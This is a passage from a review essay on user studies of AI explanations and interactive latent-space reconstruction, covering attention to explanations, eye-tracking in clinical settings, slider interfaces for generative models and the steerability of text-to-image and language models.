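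The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people think more carefully, but the tools took more effort to use than the ready-made charts and didn't improve accuracy. This suggests that sliders and buttons don't necessarily make people engage. It is weaker evidence against interactive reconstruction, because people could answer these multiple-choice questions without touching the controls.

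### The instruction that 87% of people missed

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations. They had assumed that participants would read the explanations, and found by accident that they did not always do so.

Participants in this online study saw data about 15 university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which data had influenced the suggestion, given as text, a bar chart or coloured highlighting in the data table.

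The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one of the explanations shown to the text and bar-chart groups. Of the participants in those groups who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction. Across all 283 people in the analysis, 44.8% of final decisions took less than five seconds, though including 72 people who saw no explanation may have raised this figure.

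The quick decisions were no less accurate. People were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 67% of the time when they took more than 20. Average accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, so someone who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanations would have scored 73.3%, slightly above the average final score.

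This doesn't mean reading was useless, since people probably decided fastest on the easiest cases. They took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. To find out whether reading helps, we would have to compare people who did and didn't read on equally hard cases.

Spillner and colleagues now think they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case of the set, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. A few may also have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew to be wrong. The 87% is best understood as the share of people who missed or disregarded one sentence in an explanation they didn't need, not the share who ignored explanations in general.

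### Persuasion without discrimination

The explanations had more influence when the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, as with no explanation. People also spent about four times as long on their final decision when they had a text. This includes reading time, but it shows that not everyone skipped the text.

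Text explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI to follow its advice, but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the disagreements where it was right and 73% of those where it was wrong, compared with 48% and 34% for participants overall. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

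Asking for a first choice is also a kind of cognitive forcing. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which forcing designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, although people liked the forcing designs less. But a first choice can make people stubborn. In the dropout study, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time. Making people think about a decision does not necessarily make them study the explanation that follows.

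### Students who opened explanations

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of whether people look, and some of the highest rates of engagement come from tutoring. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which several choices have to fit a set of rules. The program gives students hints, each with a button that opens an explanation of why the program gave that hint. Students could follow the hints and finish the exercises without pressing the button.

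Of the 30 students who had this button and received at least one hint, 24 used it. On average, these 24 opened the explanations for three quarters of their hints and looked at them for 38.5 seconds per hint, though times ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. The six who never opened an explanation said that the hint was already clear or that they hadn't wanted it in the first place.

Students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, looked at the explanations for longer. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed this up by recruiting only students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. When these students had to press the button to see the explanations, seven of the 16 pressed it, and only three went beyond the first page.

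Another group of 20 similar students saw the first page automatically beside each hint, and 14 of them opened more pages. On average, this group looked at the explanations for 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the group with the button. They looked at the automatic page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for five seconds or less after that.

Of the nine students who never pressed the button, four said they saw no need for an explanation, three said they hadn't noticed the button, and two said they wanted to concentrate on the problem. In a click log, all nine would appear to have ignored the explanation, but the three who hadn't noticed the button might have used it if it had been placed elsewhere.

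The evidence on whether looking helped is mixed. Conati and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between students who opened explanations and students who had none, although those who opened them trusted the hints more. Bahel and colleagues found that students who saw the first page automatically made 70% of the possible improvement between two tests, compared with 20% for the group with the button. That is a very large effect for a change in layout, and the study had fewer than 40 students, so it needs repeating.

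Tutoring also gives people a better reason to look at a visualisation than most crowdsourced studies do. These students spent two to three hours trying to learn something and took a test at the end. The workers who predicted the AI's decisions about food spent an average of seven minutes on the whole study and were paid a flat $2.

### Doctors, nurses and the difference between looking and using

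Medical studies show why time spent looking at an explanation is a poor measure of whether people use it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The doctors chose drug doses, saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses.

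The doctors looked at all four explanations, giving each between 3.3 and 6.1 times the share of gaze that its size on the screen would predict. When the AI recommended an unsafe dose, they looked at the AI screen more often, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation. The average number of looks at the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to show whether this increase was real.

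How often a doctor looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful the doctor rated it. Looks at the AI's display also showed no clear relation to how far the doctors moved their doses towards its advice. A long look can mean that someone is learning from a display or struggling to understand it. With only 19 doctors, the lack of correlation is weak evidence, but it does not support treating gaze as a measure of understanding.

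In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone received an AI's advice, which was right on 18 of 24 X-rays. Half of the participants could also open a card describing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for.

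When the AI was wrong, people who had access to the card looked back and forth between the AI's advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray, as we would expect if they were using the card to check the advice. This is better evidence than total viewing time because it concerns what people did with the information. More checking doesn't necessarily lead to better judgements, and Han and colleagues focus on the checking.

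An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people reviewed shift plans with an AI's advice. When the advice came with explanations, the median share of their gaze on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But people might also check less because an explanation reassures them, whether or not the advice is sound. The X-ray card had the opposite effect, perhaps because it showed people where to look in the original image.

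### How much of this applies to generative models?

The displays in these experiments explained decisions, predictions, hints or advice. None of the experiments tested whether people understood a model of the form x = g(z). In most of them, people could easily do without the explanation because they had another way to reach an answer, such as the AI's recommendation, the true fat content of a meal or their own knowledge of who earns a high income.

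Participants in the single-dimension task have much less information to work from, because they cannot know what a hidden dimension does before seeing examples of it. Guessing gets only a third of the answers right, yet crowd workers using exemplars averaged between 61% and 81%, depending on the model and dataset. Feedback may have helped a little, but there were only two questions about each dimension, so most of the workers' advantage over guessing must have come from the exemplars.

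The workers' mistakes also suggest that they looked at the display. They had particular trouble with horizontal position on dSprites only when shown traversals, and the display's format could hardly have affected people who weren't looking at it. Some workers may still have guessed on some questions, and Ross and colleagues did not track their eyes. But widespread skipping of the display is a poor explanation for why the task failed to separate the models. The results fit better with workers matching pictures by eye, which requires looking at the display.

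Dang and colleagues' study of face sliders provides the closest evidence on an optional display for a generative model. People could have ignored the preview images and relied on the main picture, but they made fewer slider movements with the previews, so at least some of them used the previews.

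## Does a good reconstruction score show understanding or only search?

Interactive reconstruction requires participants to use the visualisation, but they can do so without learning what its sliders do. They can move each slider in turn until the agreement percentage stops rising. Ross and colleagues accepted from the start that people could complete the task without understanding the model, but expected understanding to make them quicker and more reliable. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of understanding.

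### When moving one slider at a time is enough

Suppose the picture shows a white square 14 pixels wide, and the target is the same square 4 pixels further right and 6 pixels higher. For two squares of equal size, the dSprites agreement formula comes down to the fraction of the target that the movable square covers. If the square is a pixels off horizontally and b pixels off vertically, and neither is more than 14, then

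agreement = (14 − a)(14 − b) / 196

The participant starts at 10 × 8 / 196, or 41%, and needs 90%.

Two models might both be able to put the square anywhere. One has separate sliders for horizontal and vertical position. In the other, each step on slider A moves the square 2 pixels right and 1 pixel up, and each step on slider B moves it 2 pixels right and 1 pixel down.

| | Separate sliders | Tilted sliders |
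|---|---|---|
| Start | 41% | 41% |
| First slider moved to its best position | 57% | 71% |
| Second slider moved to its best position | 100% | 71% |

With separate sliders, the participant finishes in one pass without needing to know which slider does what. With tilted sliders, raising A by two steps lines the square up horizontally but leaves it 4 pixels too low. Moving either slider alone then lowers the percentage. For example, lowering B by one step lifts the square 1 pixel but also moves it 2 pixels left, and agreement drops to 67%. The participant has to raise A by two more steps and lower B by two, so that the sideways movements cancel. Someone who knows what the sliders do can work this out, but not by following the percentage alone.

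This kind of search can succeed with mixed dimensions and fail with disentangled ones. If A and B moved the square equally far sideways and vertically, moving A to its best position would give 86% agreement, and moving B would then complete the match. In the earlier Sinelines example, where the dimensions are disentangled, a participant who follows the percentage stops at a slope of 0.26 with 66% agreement. Lowering the intercept from there barely changes the percentage until the intercept reaches 1.5, and then the percentage falls. Slope and intercept are separate properties, but they jointly determine which points match.

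The percentage is also useless when the two squares don't overlap, because it stays at 0% through small movements. The participant then has to look at the picture.

### What the students did

The ten students in the MNIST think-aloud study used both approaches. With the semi-supervised model, one started with the dials they understood and already had an idea which way to move them. Another said they had the task down to "a more exact science".

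When students didn't understand the dimensions, they tended to follow the percentage. One described watching a single slider to see whether the percentage reached a "local max". Some took the dials in order, while another chose them more or less at random. They generally did this reluctantly. One student tried hard to find out what the autoencoder's dials meant before giving up and "finicking" with them.

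Another student found this kind of search less demanding than trying to understand a complicated model, and said they could hold a conversation while searching. Ross and colleagues think this may be why the students' effort ratings differed less between models than their frustration and understanding ratings did. A low effort rating can therefore mean either that a model is easy to understand or that the participant has stopped trying to understand it.

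These remarks suggest that people don't only search, because the same students changed their approach from one model to another. It is harder to tell what the silent crowd workers were doing. Ross and colleagues observed that people who understood the dimensions could set them in one pass, while people who didn't went round the sliders many times. But with the separate sliders in the example above, someone following the percentage would also need only one pass.

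Overshooting might help distinguish understanding from search. Someone who is searching has to move a slider past its best position to find it, while someone who knows what the dimension does can stop near it. Ross and colleagues saved enough data to count overshoots, but none of their five measures counts them.

### Do people improve with practice?

To see whether people learned, Ross and colleagues compared how they did on early and late questions about each model. They used the first two and last two of five questions on the synthetic datasets, and the first three and last three of seven on MNIST. People improved most consistently with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models. With autoencoders, they sometimes got worse, perhaps because they were giving up.

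Practice with the interface can't easily explain this difference, since it should help with every model. But participants may also get better at searching if, after a couple of questions, they notice which sliders make the biggest difference and start with those, without knowing what they change. Participants giving up would also widen the gap between models, even if nobody had learned anything. Two or three questions at each end are few for measuring learning, and Ross and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison.

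The MNIST results also leave out people who matched none of the seven digits. Ross and colleagues kept 88% of the workers who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model, but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The autoencoder's learning results therefore come from its more successful users. If we count the excluded workers as having solved nothing, the autoencoder's completion rate falls from 35% to about 15%, while the semi-supervised model's falls from 71% to about 62%.

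Some of the excluded workers had overlooked the digit buttons on models that had them, so these adjusted figures are rough. Even so, more than half of the people given the larger autoencoder matched no digits, so searching was not a reliable way to score well with that model.

### Are some models just easier to search?

Ross and colleagues also consider that all participants may be searching, and that some models may have less to search through. They judge the size of this search space by how accurately a model rebuilds unfamiliar data. A model that rebuilds many different digits well can draw a wider variety of images, so someone moving sliders at random should take longer to find the right one.

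They concede that this may partly explain the autoencoder's poor results on MNIST, but give two counterexamples. The semi-supervised model had a lower reconstruction error than the β-TCVAE (20.8 against 25.4), which suggests a larger search space, yet people did better with it. The Sinelines formula had the highest completion rate even though it can draw every curve in the dataset exactly.

The Sinelines result is good evidence that the size of the search space isn't the whole explanation, but the MNIST comparison is less convincing. Ross and colleagues report reconstruction error and completion rate for six MNIST models and, apart from the β-TCVAE, people solved more questions with the models that had higher error. The same was true of the three dSprites models. This doesn't prove that a small search space helped, because training methods that disentangle the dimensions often make reconstructions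 less accurate too.

A bigger problem is that how hard a space is to search depends on more than its size. The models with separate and tilted sliders can draw exactly the same squares, so their search spaces are equally large, but following the percentage works only with the separate sliders. Ross and colleagues' examples therefore don't rule out that people did better with disentangled models because those models were easier to search one slider at a time.

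Whether a good score shows understanding or only search matters more for judging people than for ranking models. Separate sliders are usually easier both to understand and to search, so the reconstruction task may rank models correctly even if some participants learn nothing. But one person's high score doesn't show that they could describe or predict what a slider will do.

### Controlling a system without knowing how it works

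Psychologists have found the same gap between control and knowledge in other tasks. In the Sugar Factory, a simulated factory, participants set the number of workers and try to keep sugar production on target. According to *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model*, people do better than chance but far from perfectly, and even successful participants often can't describe how the system works. Simple rules, such as changing the workforce when production is off target, account for up to 86% of participants' first ten choices. Telling people how the system is structured generally doesn't improve their performance.

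People can understand a system without being able to describe it, and a verbal test would miss that understanding. One MNIST student felt they knew "physically" what some dials were doing but couldn't find the words.

The experiment in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* tests what participants know without asking them to describe it. Participants see the settings of several inputs and predict whether each output will increase, decrease or stay the same. They then have seven attempts to bring the outputs to specified values. Interactive reconstruction tests only whether participants can reach a target, not whether they can predict the effect of a change. To test prediction with Sinelines, researchers could show participants a curve and ask whether raising a particular slider will lift its right-hand end.

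Scores on the two kinds of test are related, but not closely. *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* mentions correlations of around 0.41 between knowledge and performance, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. The correlation could be quite different for sliders and pictures, where people immediately see the effect of each movement.

A fair test of knowledge also has to account for what each person has seen. Someone who has moved the frequency slider only while the wave was flat has had no chance to learn what it does. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* therefore scored answers against the behaviour each participant had observed while exploring, rather than against the full system. The slider logs that Ross and colleagues kept would allow similar scoring for reconstruction.

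Having a target may hinder learning. Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, review evidence that people with narrow goals learn less about a new system's overall structure. They are also less likely to vary one thing at a time, which can help them learn. This fits Sweller's argument about specific goals.

With some image tools, users can steer towards a picture they like without learning what any latent dimension controls. In *Human-in-the-Loop Differential Subspace Search in High-Dimensional Latent Space*, by Chiu, Koyama and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses a small part of a latent space for the user to explore. In *SwipeGANSpace* (2024), people only swipe to choose between pictures, and an algorithm decides which dimension to vary next.

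### GANSlider: removing the percentage

Dang and colleagues didn't show their 138 participants an agreement percentage, because Ross and colleagues had reported that some people relied on it and ignored the sliders. Participants instead had to compare a StyleGAN2 face with a target by eye. There was no time limit or required level of similarity, and participants decided when to press "done" or "skip".

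Each participant rebuilt seven faces with plain sliders and seven with sliders that each showed five preview images. Each set of seven used 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. Half the participants began with the plain version. The program chose a random face, set every slider to its midpoint and made the target by shifting each slider's value by a random amount. Moving one slider updated the previews on all the others, so people could see how each slider would change the current face.

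With plain sliders, people mostly worked down the list from the top. At first they tended to move away from the target because they were trying out sliders to see what each one did. With previews, people no longer made these early moves away from the target, and they chose sliders in a more varied order. They also overshot the correct position an estimated 28% less often.

Previews saved more movements as the number of sliders grew. Dang and colleagues' coefficients imply that each extra slider added about 7% more movements with previews and 19% without them.

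But the final faces were hardly any closer to their targets with previews. Dang and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between the sliders and their correct positions, and by the difference between the two faces according to a face-recognition model. Previews had no significant overall effect on either measure. They slowed the loss of slider accuracy as sliders were added, but only by about 7%. They also didn't significantly change completion time, which rose by about 23 seconds for each extra slider.

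The previews may have taken time to study. They also took 0.7 to 2.5 seconds to update, which could have hidden a small gain in speed. Participants always did the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison between few and many sliders. These limitations don't affect the main contrast in the results, which is that previews clearly changed how people worked but had little effect on how well they did.

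Fewer slider movements don't necessarily mean better understanding, either. The previews showed people some of what they would otherwise have found by moving the sliders, but people didn't rate individual sliders as significantly easier to interpret. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly gave people "interaction knowledge", meaning they learned to use the sliders effectively without necessarily being able to explain them.

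Researchers who compare models using the same interface also need to match how quickly the display updates. If a large network takes two seconds to redraw a picture and a small one responds immediately, people are doing different tasks, even if the two screens look the same.

### LatentGandr: choosing a starting point

GANSlider uses one set of directions for the whole latent space. Li and colleagues instead divide the space into neighbourhoods and find the main directions of variation within each. Their interface, LatentGandr, shows the neighbourhoods as a map of thumbnails. Users choose a neighbourhood, then adjust the picture by picking images from grids, each of which varies two dimensions.

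In the LatentGandr pilot study with 15 students, both interfaces offered eight dimensions, and neither showed an agreement percentage. The students had about half an hour of training. They were about equally accurate with the two interfaces, but needed more interactions and more time with LatentGandr. The paper concludes that LatentGandr "outperforms" methods like GANSlider based on calculations of how well its dimensions fit the latent space, not on the students' performance.

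Accuracy here meant distance in StyleGAN2's latent space, which doesn't always match how similar pictures look. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the LatentGandr picture was further from the target by this measure but looked more like it. They report several such cases, but didn't ask independent judges to compare the pictures.

Students found LatentGandr better for choosing a starting point and GANSlider better for fine adjustments, and some suggested combining them. They found the meaning of the dimensions somewhat unclear in both. They also asked for a similarity percentage, which Dang and colleagues had left out. Without it, people can't adjust the sliders just to raise a number, but they can still move each one until the picture looks as close as possible to the target.

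### LAPEX: exploring a classifier

An interactive display may help more with some questions than with others. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Embeddings to Exploration* with LAPEX, a tool for studying an image classifier. LAPEX uses a VAE to generate images between the real ones, so people can see how the classifier would label them. Sixteen computer scientists answered questions about classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, once with LAPEX and once with a static map that placed similar images close together. The study didn't include a reconstruction task.

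In one task, people had to identify what would have to change in an image for the classifier to put it in a different class. They averaged 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map. The difference was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from 4 to 52 percentage points. Vanbrabant and colleagues call the comparison underpowered for an effect of this size.

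The static map seemed better for showing boundaries between classes. When people had to draw a boundary and explain it, scores didn't differ significantly, although the researchers say in their design guidelines that people did better with the static map. Among the eight participants who used the static map second, confidence was higher with it than with LAPEX. The researchers attribute this to the map's clearer clusters, but warn that such clusters can make people overconfident.

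LAPEX could mislead people too. In another task, participants ranked three regions by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real images, but LAPEX could fill it with generated ones that the classifier labelled confidently. Nine of the 16 participants ranked this empty region higher with LAPEX than they had with the static map.

The improvement on the first task doesn't necessarily mean that people understood the classifier better. With LAPEX, they could move a slider between two images and watch for the point where the predicted label changed, which is close to reading the answer off the screen. They kept the tool while answering, so the study didn't measure what they could have predicted without it. The static map couldn't show generated images, so LAPEX gave people more information as well as more control.

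Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend studying how people reason with such tools as well as how many answers they get right. In their own study, some of the clearest differences were in what people compared and what they trusted.

### How many dimensions can people handle?

Search and understanding both get harder as dimensions are added, but at different rates. Going from five dimensions to ten doubles the number of sliders for someone who searches by moving one at a time, while the number of pairs rises from 10 to 45 for someone who wants to learn how each pair of dimensions interacts. Most of this learning is unnecessary if the model's dimensions rarely interact.

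Ross and colleagues expected people to struggle with "many tens or hundreds" of dimensions, but Dang and colleagues found that the task could become challenging with only five to ten. With each extra slider, participants' odds of rating individual sliders as easier to interpret fell by about a third. The sliders followed StyleGAN2's directions of variation from largest to smallest, so later ones tended to have subtler effects, which may partly explain the fall in ratings.

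Ross and colleagues think a model with 100 dimensions may be impossible to understand unless people need to consider only a small subset at once. They suggest letting people label or group the dimensions, or testing people on a few dimensions at a time. Testing a subset makes the task manageable but misses any interactions with the dimensions left out.

LatentGandr uses neighbourhoods to limit the number of dimensions, but it needs more neighbourhoods to cover the space when each has fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that looking for the right neighbourhood can become tedious. The dimensions also differ between neighbourhoods, so what a person learns about a control in one may not hold in the next.

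## What does reconstruction measure in text-to-image and language models?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It still has the form x = g(z), but z now consists of random noise, which the program generates from a number called the seed, and a long list of numbers, which it computes from the prompt. There are far too many numbers to give each one a slider, so users change the words instead. Researchers can still set a reconstruction task, in which people try to match the target by writing prompts.

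Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, turned this task into an online game. Players wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, after each one, saw the new picture and a similarity score from 0 to 100. In three months, the game recorded 51,026 prompts for 191 targets from up to 2,250 players.

Vodrahalli and Zou used the data to measure steerability, or how well users can get a model to produce an output they want. They sorted the scores into five bands, estimated how often players moved from each band to every other, and calculated the expected number of prompts needed to score above 80. For example, if players scoring between 61 and 80 reached the top band with one prompt in five and otherwise stayed in their band, they would need five more prompts on average. Players needed relatively few prompts for cities and nature and more for fantasy scenes.

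This calculation doesn't account for learning, because it treats a player's second and twentieth prompts alike if the previous scores were in the same band. It also doesn't separate targets that were hard to describe from targets that were hard for the model to draw. At least 77 of the targets were real images. The rest were mostly AI-generated, but with a different seed from the one the players had to use. Vodrahalli and Zou reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by picking seeds that allowed a fairly close match.

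### Two reasons for falling short

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two difficulties. Let X be the set of all possible pictures and S the set that a given model can produce. A reward function r gives each picture a number for how well it suits a particular user, and h is the picture that the user ends up with. If r*(A) is the highest reward available in a set A, the user's total shortfall is r*(X) − r(h). Subtracting and adding r*(S) splits it in two:

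r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the part of the shortfall due to the limits of what the model can make. The second is the steerability gap, the part due to the user not getting the best picture the model can make. Suppose a user would give their ideal logo 10 points. If the model's best possible logo scores 8 and the user ends up with one that scores 5, the producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3.

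Researchers usually can't calculate either gap, because they don't know the user's reward function and can't search everything the model might produce. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by generating a target x′ with the model and asking the user to reproduce it. The reward is then minus the distance from the target:

r(x) = −d(x, x′)

The highest possible reward is 0, for the target x′ itself. The model produced this target, so x′ belongs to S as well as X. Therefore r*(X) and r*(S) are both 0, and there is no producibility gap. This leaves only the steerability gap, which is 0 − r(h), or d(h, x′). Ross and colleagues drew their targets from the model for the same reason.

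In the slider task, the right settings reproduce the target exactly, but someone who types the exact prompt behind a target picture usually gets a different picture because the seed has changed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, one of the models in the study, has about 4.3 billion possible seeds. The steerability gap therefore includes some distance that no choice of words could reliably remove. Researchers could estimate this distance by rerunning the original prompt with new seeds and measuring how far the results are from the target.

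### Ten image models, five attempts each

Vafa and colleagues tested ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and two Flux models. They made each target image by giving the model a random caption from a large collection. The 277 participants, recruited on the survey site Prolific, worked on 554 targets in total. Participants had five attempts at each target and saw the picture each prompt produced before writing the next one.

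Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with each of the participants' 2,770 pictures if they had been trying to make the target themselves. They were dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures. They were very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%.

Further attempts helped only a little. When raters compared a participant's first and fifth pictures, they judged the fifth closer to the target 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon-flash.

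Language is part of the difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of instructing computers in everyday language, argues that describing a particular image in words is less efficient than drawing or filming it. But incomplete descriptions can't be the whole explanation. When Vafa and colleagues asked raters whether each prompt better described the target or the picture the model had made from it, the raters chose the target for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

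Participants therefore often described the target reasonably well but got a different picture. The rise from 54% to 62% suggests that they responded by describing the target more fully, while the model still failed to follow their descriptions. Someone who had learned how the model responds to words could adjust for this, and might even write a prompt that sounded wrong to other people but produced the right picture.

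In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo easier to steer by restricting it to one, two or three seeds. With fewer seeds, participants got closer to their targets (a smaller steerability gap), but the model came less close to pictures made by other models (a larger producibility gap). A model that could produce only one picture would get a perfect steerability score even if its users knew nothing about it. Comparing steerability scores across models is therefore risky unless the models can produce a similar range of outputs.

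### Headlines without the target's words

With a language model, a participant could solve the task by telling the model to repeat the target. Vafa and colleagues blocked this shortcut in a smaller study of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style to create the target. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the target. Their prompts could not include words that appeared only in the target.

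In one example, the original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before. The target headline described the son as the "progeny" of a "'Sopranos' icon" and mentioned a critical analysis of his "artistic evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the resulting headline included both "artistic evolution" and "a critical examination". The participant kept adding instructions, and by the fifth attempt the headline contained neither phrase, although it now included the son's full name.

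This was fairly typical. Across 62 participants and 118 targets, raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the headlines. In 47% of cases (standard error 3 percentage points), they judged the last headline closer to the target than the first, so there was no sign of improvement.

The ban on words makes the result harder to interpret. It removes a shortcut that would have made the task meaningless, but it also stops participants from steering the model in the most natural way, by naming the words they want. They had to hint at "progeny" without using it, so their scores partly depended on vocabulary and skill at paraphrase. The study is better evidence that people struggle to steer a model by indirect description than that they can't get the headlines they want in ordinary use.

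### How much improvement comes from trying again?

In the image study, participants' best attempts scored on average 23% higher than their first on DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to imitate human judgements of similarity. The best of five different pictures would probably score higher than the first even if participants learned nothing, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that they learned how the model responds to prompts.

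Vafa and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated tries with a blind-rewriting baseline. They took 100 of the participants' sequences of attempts and gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each, asking for several more detailed variations. GPT-4o saw neither the target nor any picture the image model had made, so it couldn't respond to feedback. The researchers generated a picture from each variation and calculated

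share recovered = (average gain from the best blind rewrite) / (average gain from the person's best attempt)

Both gains were measured from the person's first picture, and a gain counted as zero if none of the rewrites did better. GPT-4o recovered 52% of the human improvement with four rewrites, the same number of further attempts that people had after their first prompt, and 87% with 20.

The increase from 52% to 87%, a factor of 1.7, is close to what chance alone would produce. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 21 would average 1.89, which is 1.6 times as far.

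GPT-4o was asked to add detail, and some of its additions may have reflected what pictures usually contain rather than luck, so the 52% is not an exact measure of how much of people's improvement was luck. People gained about twice as much as GPT-4o with the same number of tries, so they may still have learned something. On the eight models other than DALL-E, the average DreamSim score also rose from 0.64 on the first attempt to 0.70 on the fifth. That rise doesn't depend on picking the best attempt, so participants were probably making some use of what they saw.

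A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that people adapt to a model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people each try to copy one of 15 pictures in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. The targets came from outside the models, so the scores mix the producibility and steerability gaps. But the researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removed much of the variation caused by the random seed.

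People did better with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got about half of that improvement, so the other half came from people writing different prompts for the newer model. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were 24% longer, and gave no significant benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2. People didn't know which model they had, so they must have been responding to its pictures, but they may have learned only that more detailed prompts worked better.

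In the same experiment, GPT-4's hidden rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%, often because it added irrelevant details. Blind rewriting may have succeeded in Vafa and colleagues' study because they counted only the best of several rewrites, whereas Jahani and colleagues averaged over all of them. Adding details without seeing the target can make a typical picture worse while making it more likely that one of many will be close.

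Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, also found that people who refined their prompts got substantially closer to a target, according to both human judges and automatic measures. But people can get closer to one target without learning how the model responds more generally. Someone who has learned this should do better on the first attempt at a new target, before any feedback. Vafa and colleagues' study was poorly suited to detecting such an improvement because each person had only two targets on average.

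### Better steering without more understanding

Vafa and colleagues then tried to make steering easier with a method they call image steering. The user writes one prompt and gets a picture. The program shows two variations of it, and the user chooses one or keeps the current picture. The picture they have after four rounds is their final answer.

The program makes each variation by mixing the picture's noise with new random noise ε:

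new noise = [(1 − s) × old noise + s × ε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s controls the size of the change. At s = 0.1 the old noise has a weight of 0.99 and the new noise 0.11, so the picture changes slightly. At s = 0.5 the weights are equal, and at s = 1 the program starts from entirely new noise. The division keeps the overall amount of noise constant.

The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to set the size of the changes in each round. Training needed 60,000 practice runs, too many for human participants, so a simple program replaced them and always chose the picture with the highest DreamSim similarity to the target.

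The comparison of the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 participants. Some target images came from ordinary captions, and others were geometric tile patterns that are hard to describe in words.

| Method | Average gain, ordinary pictures | Last picture closer than first | Average gain, tiles | Last picture closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
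| Image steering | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Image steering with reinforcement learning | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Image steering with reinforcement learning produced more than twice the average gain of rewriting prompts on both kinds of target. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the gain from rewriting prompts on ordinary pictures had a standard error of 0.010. The comparison also favours image steering, because its users saw eight new pictures after the first, while people rewriting prompts saw four. Image-steering users could also keep a good picture, but people rewriting prompts were scored on their last one even if an earlier attempt had been closer.

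The gain, whatever its size, didn't come from understanding the model better. Users only had to recognise which of three pictures looked most useful for reaching the target. The program didn't explain the variations, and each one was a new random change, so users couldn't learn what a control did and use that in the next round. A separate program, which stood in for people during training, did the same task using only a measure of similarity.

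This makes the search objection to slider-based reconstruction more concrete, because the score improved even though users had no lasting controls to learn. A steerability score therefore depends on both the model and its interface, and a better interface can raise the score by reducing what users need to know.

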